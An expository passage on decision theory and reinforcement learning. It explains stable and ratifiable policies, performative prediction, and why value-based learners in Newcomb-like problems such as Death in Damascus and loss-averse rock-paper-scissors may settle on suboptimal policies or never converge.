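Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the learner draw a model at random and having the environment respond to the model drawn. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have done better on the data produced by all the draws. With convex losses, they find mixtures that are arbitrarily close to stable, even if the data change abruptly with the model.

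For example, in the case where Death goes to the likelier city, suppose the agent draws d = 0.5 or d = 0.49 with equal probability, and Death responds to the policy she has drawn. He goes to Damascus in one case and Aleppo in the other, and she earns 4.95 on average. Any fixed policy would average exactly 5 against the same two responses. Her shortfall is 0.05, and she can make it arbitrarily small by raising 0.49 towards 0.5.

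But a stable mixture is not a strongly ratifiable policy. If Death knew only that she was drawing between d = 0.5 and d = 0.49, he would treat her as an agent with d = 0.495 and wait in Aleppo. The guarantee holds only if Death learns which policy she drew but not which city she then draws. Mandal explicitly makes the same assumption.

Mandal shows that even these mixtures may fail when the policy also affects transitions. In a two-step version of his example, the agent chooses between two actions at each step and receives a reward only if she survives both steps. One action is safe, and the other ends the process with probability 0.2. The environment makes the same action safe at both steps, whichever choice is worse for the agent's policy.

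Suppose that the policies she draws are all close to an even mixture, and that each action is the safe one for half of them. She survives each step with probability about 0.9, and both steps with probability about 0.81. If she always took the same action, she would survive with probability 1 in half the cases and 0.8² = 0.64 in the others, an average of 0.82. So the two actions look equally good at any single step, but committing to one of them gives a higher chance of survival. Mandal proves that no mixture can remove the advantage of committing to a fixed policy, which is at least 0.0025 in survival probability with these numbers. If the policy affects only rewards, mixtures can again come as close to stability as one likes.

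Restricting the environment's response instead can make a single stable model easier to find. Let ρ measure how strongly the model influences the data, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of a suitable stable mixture gives a single stable model. Under the standard conditions, stable models exist for every finite ρ, but Farina and Perdomo report that finding one is PPAD-hard when ρ is clearly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria, and nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest problems in it.

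*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a simple family of hard problems. A model x has loss ½‖x‖² − x·z, and deploying it produces the data z = g(x). For fixed data, the best model is x = z, if z is an allowed model. A stable model therefore satisfies x = g(x), so finding one means finding a fixed point of g. Similarly, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a strongly ratifiable policy exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one.

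### How far a ratifiable policy can fall short

A strongly ratifiable policy cannot be much worse than the optimal one if the environment responds only slightly. Write V_π(π′) for the expected reward of π′ when the environment responds to π, and suppose that changing the response can raise the expected reward of any policy by at most δ. If π is strongly ratifiable on every state and π* is optimal, then

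V_π*(π*) ≤ V_π(π*) + δ ≤ V_π(π) + δ.

The step to V_π(π*) changes only the environment's response, and the next step holds because π is optimal in its own environment. So a strongly ratifiable policy loses at most δ. The quadratic example comes close to this limit, with a loss of 24.5025 where δ is 25.

Mandal and colleagues derive a more elaborate bound for the stable policies that their algorithm finds. It also shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive, but grows very quickly with the discount factor. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10. Ignoring constant factors, the bound falls below 10 only when the sensitivity is less than about 0.0000004. Mandal and colleagues expect a more careful analysis to improve the bound.

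In performative prediction, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lσ/m apart, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data, σ is how quickly the data can change with the model, and m is the curvature of the loss. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) bounds both the distance and the extra loss for a robust version of the problem.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that such bounds may guarantee little. For some problems, the only stable model is the worst possible one, and its loss can exceed the minimum by any amount. One example is the family of problems with loss ½x² − xz. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and deploying x produces the data z = 0.8x. The best model for that data is 0.8x, so repeated refitting shrinks x towards 0, the only stable point. But the loss of x on its own data is ½x² − 0.8x² = −0.3x², which is highest at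 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. The bound guarantees only that the stable and optimal models are at most 1.6 apart, and every allowed model is already within 1 of the stable one.

In this example ρ is 0.8, so the influence is weak enough for refitting to converge. Conditions that make a stable model easy to reach therefore don't make it good. For this reason, Chen and Huang aim for the performatively optimal policy instead, though Mandal notes that methods for doing so need their own regularity conditions.

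### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

Bell and colleagues describe a game in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is the worst one available. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each action with the same probability as she does. She receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

Let r, p and s be her probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Rock wins against scissors and loses to paper, so its q-value is s − 10p. Similarly, paper has a q-value of r − 10s and scissors one of p − 10r. Weighting these by her own probabilities gives what the policy earns:

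r(s − 10p) + p(r − 10s) + s(p − 10r) = −9(rp + ps + sr).

| Policy | q-value of rock | q-value of paper | q-value of scissors | What the policy earns | Weakly ratifiable? | Strongly ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Rock and paper, ½ each | −5 | 0.5 | −4.5 | −2.25 | No | No |
| All three, ⅓ each | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | Yes | Yes |

An agent who always plays the same action draws every time and earns 0, the most she can get. But if she always plays rock, so does her opponent, and she would win by playing paper. The same argument rules out always playing paper or scissors.

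A policy that uses exactly two actions also fails. If it mixes rock and paper, paper has a positive q-value and rock a negative one, and the other pairs work the same way.

If she uses all three actions, the q-values must be equal. They always add up to 1 − 10 = −9, so each must be −3. The equation s − 10p = −3 can be rewritten as s − ⅓ = 10(p − ⅓), and the other two become r − ⅓ = 10(s − ⅓) and p − ⅓ = 10(r − ⅓). Combining the three gives p − ⅓ = 1,000(p − ⅓), so p, r and s must all be ⅓. The uniform policy is therefore the only strongly ratifiable one. It also maximises rp + ps + sr, at ⅓, so its reward of −3 is the lowest of any policy.

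How good the uniform policy is depends on the penalty for losing. If the penalty is L instead of 10, a policy earns (1 − L)(rp + ps + sr), and the uniform policy is still the only strongly ratifiable one for any positive L. When L is below 1, it is the best policy, because a win and a loss together are worth more than two draws. When L is above 1, it is the worst. The agent therefore can't tell from strong ratifiability alone whether the uniform policy is the best or the worst.

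The opponent matters just as much. Always playing rock avoids any loss against a copy of her, but it would earn her −10 against an opponent who could see her policy and wanted to minimise her payoff. The uniform policy would still earn −3 against him, and no other policy could guarantee more, because her average payoff over his three possible replies is −3 whatever she does.

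## How exploration decides which version a learning agent must satisfy

In the examples so far, anyone who knows how the environment responds to a policy can calculate the q-values. A learning agent has to estimate them from its rewards, and it gets no rewards from actions it doesn't take. Bell and colleagues therefore need two versions of ratifiability. They prove that an agent that keeps trying every action can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. If the agent may stop trying some actions, they can guarantee only that the policy it settles on is weakly ratifiable.

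### How a value-based agent learns

A *value-based* agent has a set of Q-values and a rule that turns them into a policy. The Q-value Q_t(a | s) is the agent's estimate at time t of the value of taking action a in state s. The agents that Bell and colleagues study are also *model-free*, meaning they don't try to work out how the environment produces rewards. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent has one Q-value for one-boxing and another for two-boxing, but no concept of a predictor.

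*Q-learning* is a widely used method for updating the estimates. Suppose the agent takes action a_t in state s_t, receives the reward r_t and arrives in state s_{t+1}. It then changes one estimate:

Q_{t+1}(a_t | s_t) = (1 − α_t) × Q_t(a_t | s_t) + α_t × [r_t + γ × max_a Q_t(a | s_{t+1})]

The learning rate α_t, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards the target in square brackets. In the earlier two-state example, suppose the agent goes from s0 to s1, where it values accepting at 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the old estimate for going was 0, a learning rate of ½ raises it to 4.5. In a bandit problem with γ = 0, the target is the reward.

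Two related methods differ in how they value the next state. *SARSA* uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, which may not be the one with the highest estimate. *Expected SARSA* uses the average of the estimates, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The choice of method can matter while an agent is still exploring. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example in which one of two actions is slightly better, at 75.8 against 74.9, if the agent makes no mistakes later. If the agent explores half the time, it will sometimes make a bad choice later, and the other action becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. SARSA takes these mistakes into account, unlike Q-learning.

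To choose actions, an agent could always take the one with the highest estimate, which is called the *greedy* action. Two common rules add some exploration:

- An *ε-greedy* agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining probability ε equally among the other actions.
- A *softmax* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q_t(a | s)/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature.

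Suppose the estimates are 10 for one-boxing and 4 for two-boxing. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 two-boxes 5% of the time, however large the gap between the estimates. A softmax agent two-boxes about 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 2 and about 0.25% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering ε or the temperature makes the corresponding agent greedier.

### Choosing policies by valuing actions

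The agent's rule produces a whole policy, which the environment can respond to, but the agent estimates values only for actions. Bell and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, in which the learner usually assigns values directly to policies, or to whatever else it chooses. Such a learner tends to end up with the policy that has the highest expected reward among those it considers. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that learning this way results in evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that compares "always one-box" with "always two-box" would find that the first earns 10 and the second earns 5.

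In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a finite list of policies, calculates the expected reward of each one in the worst environment it considers possible, and selects the best. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem where the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing and R is the predictor's accuracy. Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10(2R − 1) dollars to the expected contents of the opaque box but gives up the $1, so one-boxing is optimal when R is above 0.55. The agent chose the optimal policy throughout.

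However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that evaluating policies avoids the problem in principle, but not that an agent could learn the policies' values from experience. There are usually far more policies than actions. With ten states and two actions in each, a table of Q-values needs 20 entries, while there are 1,024 deterministic policies and infinitely many that randomise.

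Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict reward as a function of the policy, but leave open whether they are practical. They study value-based agents partly because methods for training them are well developed, and partly because they expect most real environments to respond directly to the policy only in some respects.

### If the agent keeps trying every action

**Theorem 2.** Let π_t be the agent's policy at time t. Suppose that:

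- the agent is **greedy in the limit**, so that for every δ > 0, the probability of choosing an action whose estimate is at least δ below the highest estimate tends to zero;
- its Q-values are **accurate in the limit**, so that if π_t converges to a policy π_∞, the estimates Q_t converge to the true values q_{π_∞}.

If the agent's policy converges to π_∞, then π_∞ is strongly ratifiable on the states that the agent visits infinitely often.

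To prove this, take a state s that the agent visits infinitely often, and suppose some action b is not a best action there under π_∞. Its q-value is then below the highest q-value by some δ > 0. The estimates converge to the q-values, so eventually they are all within δ/4 of them. From then on, the estimate for b is at least δ/2 below the highest estimate, since an error of at most δ/4 in each estimate can reduce the gap by at most δ/2. An agent that is greedy in the limit takes such an action with a probability that tends to zero. The policy converges to π_∞, so π_∞(b | s) = 0. The same is true of every other action that isn't a best one, so π_∞ takes only best actions in s.

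In Newcomb's problem, an agent that meets both conditions can settle only on always two-boxing. Suppose it settled on a policy that one-boxes with some positive probability. Two-boxing is better by 5 under every policy, so the agent's estimate for two-boxing would eventually be at least 2.5 higher than its estimate for one-boxing. Its probability of one-boxing would then tend to zero, which contradicts the supposition.

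### When the estimates become accurate

Bell and colleagues prove that a tabular agent satisfies the second condition of Theorem 2 if the NDP is continuous and the agent uses Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA with suitable learning rates and takes every action in every state infinitely often.

For each action in each state, the learning rates must have an infinite sum, so that the agent can correct any initial estimate, however wrong, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation in the rewards averages out. A rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both requirements. In a bandit problem with γ = 0, this rate makes each estimate the average of all the rewards from that action. The average includes rewards received under earlier policies, but if the policy converges, later rewards eventually outweigh them.

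The proof relies on a lemma from Singh and colleagues. The expected error in each new target is at most γ times the largest error in the current estimates, plus an extra term c_t. With γ = 0.9 and estimates that are off by at most 1, the expected target is off by at most 0.9 + c_t. If c_t tends to zero, repeated updates drive the errors to zero. In an ordinary MDP, Singh and colleagues use c_t to account for SARSA's occasional non-greedy actions. In an NDP, c_t must also account for the difference between the environment's responses to the current policy π_t and to π_∞.

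The environment must respond continuously to the policy for that difference to disappear as the policy converges. Suppose again that the predictor fills the box unless the agent is certain to two-box. An ε-greedy agent that favours two-boxing and explores less and less always retains some chance of one-boxing, so the box is always full. Its estimates approach 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing. But its policy approaches certain two-boxing, under which the true values are 0 and 5. If one-boxing were better than two-boxing only when the agent was certain to two-box, the agent would still approach certain two-boxing, which would not be ratifiable.

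All three update methods also depend on the agent being greedy in the limit. SARSA and Expected SARSA need this because their estimates use the agent's later choices. Q-learning's estimates are based on the best later choices, whether or not the agent makes them. In the two-state example, if a policy declines in s1, going has a q-value of 0, but Q-learning's estimate would be 9. An agent that is greedy in the limit would eventually accept in s1, removing the discrepancy.

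Theorem 2 applies to agents that use a neural network or another approximation instead of a table, if we assume that their estimates converge to the true q-values.

### Exploring forever, but ever less often

An agent must explore infinitely often and yet be greedy in the limit, which Singh and colleagues call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". One example is ε-greedy choice with ε = c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, so the agent takes every action infinitely often, even though ε tends to zero. If ε were 1/n², the sum would be finite, and the agent would almost certainly stop exploring at some point.

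The other example is a softmax rule with temperature C/ln n, where C is the largest gap between the highest estimate in the state and any other. With two actions, the agent then takes the one with the lower estimate with probability 1/(n + 1), and the sum of these probabilities over n is again infinite.

Infinite exploration can be very slow. With ε = 1/(2n), an agent is expected to explore only about seven times in its first million visits to a state. Theorem 2 covers this agent, but for a long time it may behave like one that has stopped exploring. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting which policy the agent would follow after a realistic amount of learning.

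Many agents keep ε or the temperature fixed, which helps them adapt if the environment changes. Singh and colleagues show that, in an ordinary MDP, SARSA with a fixed ε leads to the best policy available to an agent that must explore that much. An agent with fixed exploration is not greedy in the limit, so the theorems on ratifiability do not cover it. In Newcomb's problem, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that favours two-boxing has a policy that isn't even weakly ratifiable, because it sometimes takes the worse action. It earns 5.5 on average, compared with 5 for always two-boxing.

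A softmax agent with a fixed temperature τ also earns more than the strongly ratifiable policy. If its estimates of the two actions' values are accurate, they differ by 5, so it one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + exp(5/τ)). At a temperature of 5, it one-boxes about 27% of the time and earns about 6.34. At a temperature of 1, it one-boxes about 0.7% of the time and earns about 5.03. Lowering the temperature reduces its earnings here because the predictor responds to its tendency to one-box, even when that tendency comes only from exploration.

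### If the agent may stop trying some actions

**Theorem 5.** Suppose the agent is greedy in the limit, but its Q-values are guaranteed to be accurate in the limit only for state–action pairs it visits infinitely often. If its policy converges to π_∞, then π_∞ is weakly ratifiable on the states the agent visits infinitely often.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 2. Suppose π_∞ takes both a and b in some state that the agent visits infinitely often, and a has the higher q-value. Both actions have positive probability in the limit, so the agent takes each infinitely often and its estimates of their q-values become accurate. The estimate for b then stays below the estimate for a by at least some fixed margin. Since the agent is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking b tends to zero, which contradicts the assumption that π_∞ takes b. Therefore, all actions that π_∞ takes in such a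 state have the same q-value.

This argument does not rule out a better action that π_∞ doesn't take. The agent may have tried that action only a few times or never, so it may greatly underestimate the action's value, and it will not correct the estimate without further trials. Overestimates are less of a problem for a greedy agent, because they lead it to try the action and learn its actual value.

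An agent that never explores is an extreme case, but it can succeed. Singh and colleagues point out that greedy learning is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, even in an MDP. They add that it nevertheless produced the world's best backgammon program at the time, and good systems for controlling lifts and scheduling work on the space shuttle.

### Two learners in Newcomb's problem

A purely greedy agent in the bandit version of Newcomb's problem always one-boxes if its initial estimates are 10 for one-boxing and 4 for two-boxing. The predictor therefore always fills the opaque box, and the agent receives 10 each time. Its estimate for one-boxing stays at 10, and its estimate for two-boxing stays at 4 because it never two-boxes. If it two-boxed once without changing its policy, it would receive 15.

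This policy is optimal, although only weakly ratifiable, so the agent earns more than it would if its estimates were correct.

A purely greedy agent could never discover the 15, whatever its initial estimates. Whenever it two-boxes, two-boxing is its whole policy, so the box is empty and it receives 5. It can therefore only observe the values of the two deterministic policies, 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. Suppose its learning rate is ½ and its initial estimates are 10 for one-boxing and 12 for two-boxing. It two-boxes, receives 5 and lowers its estimate for two-boxing to 8.5. From then on, it one-boxes. If its initial estimates were 4 and 5, it would two-box forever and never learn that one-boxing yields 10.

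Now consider an agent that explores ε-greedily. For simplicity, suppose it holds each policy fixed until both its estimates are accurate, then revises the policy and reduces ε.

| Stage | ε | Greedy action | Probability of one-boxing | New estimate for one-boxing | New estimate for two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 10 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | One-box | 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
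| 2 | 0.05 | Two-box | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 0.01 | Two-box | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

In stage 1, the agent two-boxes one time in ten and usually receives 15, since the predictor usually expects one-boxing. This raises its estimate for two-boxing to 14, so two-boxing becomes its greedy action. The box is then nearly always empty. When the value of two-boxing has fallen to 5.5, one-boxing is worth only 0.5, so the agent has no reason to switch back. As ε tends to zero, its earnings approach 5.

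Both of the exploring agent's estimates were correct for the policy it was following when it made them. By exploring, it learned what two-boxing was worth for an agent that usually one-boxed, but not what two-boxing would be worth as a policy. The greedy agent was wrong about two-boxing and kept earning 10.

Despite that outcome, exploration can also help an agent. In the two-state example, a greedy agent that initially values staying at 1 and going at 0 would stay forever and earn 1. An agent that kept exploring would eventually try accepting in s1 and could learn the policy worth 9. In Death in Damascus, a greedy agent with initial estimates of 2 for staying and −1 for fleeing would stay forever and earn nothing, although fleeing once would give it 10.

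### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists have a related concept for players who learn only from what they observe. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play actually takes. She may be wrong about how the others would respond off that path, because she never observes anything that contradicts her. A Nash equilibrium also requires her beliefs to be correct off that path.

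Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss a three-player game in which this leads to an outcome impossible in a Nash equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 hold opposite beliefs about what player 3 would do if he had to move. Given these beliefs, each makes a choice that helps keep player 3 from moving, so neither discovers who is wrong.

The greedy one-boxer is in a similar position. Its estimate is correct for the action it takes and wrong for the other action, which it never tries, so it can't discover the error. Weak ratifiability therefore resembles self-confirming equilibrium in allowing mistakes about what the agent doesn't try, while strong ratifiability is closer to Nash equilibrium.

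But the analogy has limits, because a player in a self-confirming equilibrium has beliefs about how *other players* will act. Dekel and colleagues allow her beliefs about untested situations to be arbitrary, but her strategy must still be a best response to them. A Q-value need not follow from any belief about the environment. In Newcomb's problem, a player who knows the payoffs and treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed will find two-boxing better by 5 whatever she believes is in it, so no such belief could support one-boxing. She also couldn't estimate the value of two-boxing at 4, since the transparent box alone is worth 5. The greedy agent can have this estimate only because it doesn't know how its rewards arise.

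Weak ratifiability is more permissive than self-confirming equilibrium in this respect, since it allows a deterministic policy to take an action that would be irrational on any belief. Self-confirming equilibrium excludes such actions wherever players actually have to choose. Dekel and colleagues propose a stricter version in which players also use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict how those opponents would act in situations that haven't arisen. A model-free agent cannot do anything similar because it has no model of the predictor.

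The exploring agent's mistake has a closer parallel in economics, known as the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship observed under one government policy may break down under another, because people adjust to the change. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) argue that both ideas depend on false beliefs about what would happen off the path of play, but that these beliefs have different effects in the two cases. The exploring agent has good data on two-boxing, but collected it while the predictor expected one-boxing. More data of the same kind would only make the agent more confident that two-boxing pays about 15.

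### Where an agent can stop

Aryal and colleagues summarise the results of Bell and colleagues by saying that value-based agents can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to optimal ones. But both theorems assume that the policy converges, and neither gives any reason to expect that it will, even when a strongly ratifiable policy exists.

Newcomb's problem illustrates this if the exploring agent revises its policy after every round instead of waiting for accurate estimates. Suppose the agent is ε-greedy with a very small ε and estimates the value of each action by averaging past rewards. It has one-boxed for so long that its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10 and hardly changes. Its estimate for two-boxing is 4, which counts as one past reward in the average.

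The first time the agent explores, it receives 15, and its estimate for two-boxing rises to 9.5. The second time, the estimate rises to about 11.3, so the agent makes two-boxing its greedy action. The predictor now expects two-boxing, and the next reward is 5. This lowers the estimate to 9.75, and the agent goes back to one-boxing after a single round. The next time it explores, it receives 15 again and the estimate rises to 10.8, then another reward of 5 lowers it to about 9.8.

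The agent may keep alternating like this. It would settle on two-boxing if its estimate for one-boxing fell far enough, but that would require it to one-box repeatedly while the box was empty. It rarely does so because it abandons two-boxing so quickly. It one-boxes in most rounds and usually earns 10. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which rules out this agent settling on one-boxing but allows it to one-box most of the time without ever settling.

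## When learning never settles on a policy

Every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy, but Bell and colleagues prove that some agents in some problems never settle on any policy. Their simulations suggest that this also happens in other cases.

### An agent that cannot play the permitted policy

In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to stay in Damascus with probability ½. An ε-greedy agent with two actions takes one with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, so it follows this policy only when ε is ½. By Theorem 2, this is the only policy the agent could converge to, but it moves away from it as ε tends to zero. Its policy therefore cannot converge if it explores infinitely often.

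Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent currently estimates that staying is better. Death goes to Damascus 99% of the time, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth 9.9. The estimate for staying falls, the occasional flight raises the estimate for fleeing, and eventually fleeing becomes the greedy action. Death then goes to Aleppo 99% of the time, and the two values swap.

The agent may end up spending half its time in each city, as an agent with the optimal policy would. But Death responds to the agent's current policy in each round, and that policy always gives one city probability 0.99 and the other 0.01. The agent therefore earns 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 per round, while the even mixture earns 5.

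### The Repellor Problem

A softmax agent can play any mixture, so it might be expected to do better. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that it can also fail. The problem has one state and three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The expected reward of action aᵢ is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + K × π(aᵢ),

where a₄ means a₁. If all three probabilities are at least ¼,

K = 4 × 13³ × (π(a₁) − ¼) × (π(a₂) − ¼) × (π(a₃) − ¼),

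and otherwise K is zero. At the uniform policy, K is about 5.09.

The uniform policy is the only strongly ratifiable one. If a strongly ratifiable policy uses all three actions, their expected rewards must be equal. When x, y and z denote π(a₁) − π(a₂), π(a₂) − π(a₃) and π(a₃) − π(a₁), equal rewards require y = −Kx, z = −Ky and x = −Kz, so x = −K³x. Since K is never negative, x must be zero, and so must y and z, which makes the policy uniform. Policies that use only one or two actions are not strongly ratifiable because some other action is better.

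Near the uniform policy, an action's expected reward rises with its own probability. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The agent therefore learns to take its most likely action even more often. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, staying more often makes staying worse.

**Theorem 6.** Suppose an agent plays the Repellor Problem, explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action. Suppose also that whenever the probabilities of two actions both converge to positive values, the difference between these probabilities, divided by the difference between the actions' Q-values, tends to infinity. Then, with probability 1, the agent's policy does not converge.

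A softmax agent meets the last condition if its temperature τ tends to zero. Near the uniform policy, two actions whose Q-values differ by D have probabilities that differ by about D/(3τ), so lowering τ magnifies small differences in the estimates.

Theorem 2 excludes every limit except the uniform policy, so only that one remains to be excluded. Let g be the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. Near the uniform policy, K is at least 4, so the term K × π(aᵢ) favours the most likely action over the least likely one by at least 4g. The other term can offset this by at most g, so the expected rewards differ by at least 3g. If the corresponding Q-values differ by D, then 3g is about D/τ. Once τ is below 1, the rewards differ by more than the estimates do, and learning tends to push the estimates further apart. Because the rewards are random, the estimates are never exactly equal,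 so there is always a gap for learning to widen.

This failure reduces reward because the uniform policy is also optimal, with an expected reward of about 2.03. If any probability is ¼ or less, K is zero and a policy earns at most ⅓.

### Simulations with softmax agents

Softmax agents settle on a policy in many problems if their temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The only strongly ratifiable policy goes to Aleppo with probability ⅔, and it is also optimal, with an expected reward of 20/3. They chose this version because a softmax agent at a very high temperature mixes evenly between the two cities whatever it has learned, which would be hard to distinguish from success in the symmetric version.

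After n rounds, the agent's temperature was 1/nᵏ, so a larger k meant faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds and counted as successful if the agent's Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 at the end. The experiment used 20,000 runs for every k that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. The graph of the success rate against k has a kink at k = 0.5, which the paper treats as genuine but does not explain.

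The threshold clearly separates always going to Aleppo, which makes Aleppo worth 5, from the ratifiable policy, which makes it worth about 6.67. It is a looser test of whether the agent has found the exact mixture, since going to Aleppo 90% of the time would also make Aleppo worth 5.5.

The speed of cooling probably matters because it determines how long the agent keeps testing the action that looks worse. If the estimates differ by 1, an agent with k = 0.3 still takes the worse-looking action about 1.8% of the time after 100 rounds. With k = 0.5, the figure is about 0.005%. For any positive k, an agent whose estimates stay a fixed distance apart will almost certainly stop exploring eventually. Theorem 5 then guarantees only weak ratifiability, and the policy of always going to Aleppo is weakly ratifiable.

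In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, an agent plays against a copy of itself and scores 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game. They ran five agents that used average past rewards as Q-values and a temperature of 1/log t after t rounds. The probability of playing rock kept oscillating in these runs, but they could not prove that it always would.

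The payoffs give some reason to believe the conjecture. Suppose an agent with the uniform policy shifts a small probability x from paper to rock. The value of rock, s − 10p, rises by 10x, and the value of paper, r − 10s, rises by x. Rock has gained 9x on paper, so the shift reinforces itself. If the penalty for losing were L instead of 10, rock would gain (L − 1)x, which is zero in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where L = 1. Bell and colleagues report that some value-based agents learn to mix uniformly in the ordinary game against an opponent who knows their policy.

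However, the proof of Theorem 6 does not carry over directly to loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. In the Repellor Problem, the most likely action is always better than the least likely one near the uniform policy. But in this game, if the agent plays rock with probability 0.36 and paper and scissors with probability 0.32 each, rock is worth −2.88, which is less than paper's −2.84. The agent shifts towards paper, then scissors, then rock again, and a proof would have to show that these cycles never die out.

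Game theorists found similar behaviour much earlier in *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. It converges in two-player zero-sum games, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can fail to converge in other games.

### How often the agent takes each action

An agent's policy may keep changing while the share of rounds in which it takes each action approaches a limit. Bell and colleagues prove three results about such limits in bandit problems, for agents whose probability of taking an action with the highest Q-value tends to 1, such as ε-greedy agents with ε tending to zero. Here q_a(b) is the value of taking b when the agent's policy is to take a with certainty.

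**Theorem 7.** If the frequencies converge, q_a(a) is the same for every action a with a positive long-run frequency.

Whenever such an agent takes a often, its policy is close to always taking a, so its estimate for a approaches q_a(a). If always taking another action did better than always taking a, the agent's estimate for that action would eventually stay higher, and the agent could not keep returning to a.

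The condition in Theorem 7 resembles weak ratifiability, since it requires the actions in use to be equally good and places no requirement on the others. But weak ratifiability compares actions under one policy, while Theorem 7 evaluates each action under a different policy. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, for example, both cities are worth 20/3 under the ratifiable mixture, but always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0. By Theorem 7, the two cities therefore cannot both have positive long-run frequencies.

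**Theorem 8.** If more than one action has a positive long-run frequency, then for each such action a there is another action b with q_a(b) ≥ q_a(a).

Otherwise, the agent might adopt action a and never find a reason to switch. Suppose two copies of an agent each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they differ. Theorem 7 would allow the agent to alternate between the two actions forever, because a policy of always choosing either one earns 1. Theorem 8 rules this out, because an agent that has settled on one action gets 0 instead of 1 when it tries the other.

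**Theorem 9.** Let U be the common value in Theorem 7, and let b be an action that the agent takes infinitely often but with long-run frequency zero. Suppose that almost all of the agent's exploratory trials of b occur while its policy assigns probability close to 1 to some action with positive frequency. Then either q_a(b) ≤ U for some action a with positive frequency, or q_b(b) < U.

An action can therefore become rare either because it looks no better than U when the agent explores it from one of its usual policies, or because it does worse than U once the agent adopts it. The condition on exploration excludes agents that test b mainly at unrepresentative moments.

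In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, Theorem 7 leaves only two possibilities: the agent nearly always stays, or it nearly always goes to Aleppo. If it nearly always stayed, U would be 0. Aleppo would be worth 10 when explored and 5 as a policy, so Theorem 9 excludes this case. If it nearly always goes to Aleppo, U is 5. Staying is worth 10 when explored but 0 as a policy, so staying can remain rare.

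The agent then repeats the same mistake at longer and longer intervals. It usually goes to Aleppo and estimates its value at about 5. Exploratory stays in Damascus give a reward of 10, and once these raise the estimate for Damascus above 5, staying becomes the agent's greedy action. Death now waits in Damascus, so the agent gets no reward until the estimate drops and it returns to Aleppo. These episodes take up a vanishing share of its time, and its average reward approaches 5, compared with 20/3 for the best policy. Its policy never converges, because always going to Aleppo is not strongly ratifiable.

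The same theorems apply to the other bandit problems. In the table, "nearly always" means with a long-run frequency of 1.

| Problem | Long-run frequencies allowed | Average reward they lead to | Reward of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Nearly always one-boxing, or nearly always two-boxing | 10 or 5 | 10 |
| Coordination game | Nearly always a, or nearly always b | 2 or 1 | 2 |
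| Death in Damascus | Some mixture of the two cities | 0 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Nearly always Aleppo | 5 | 20/3 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Some mixture of two or three actions | 0 | 0 |

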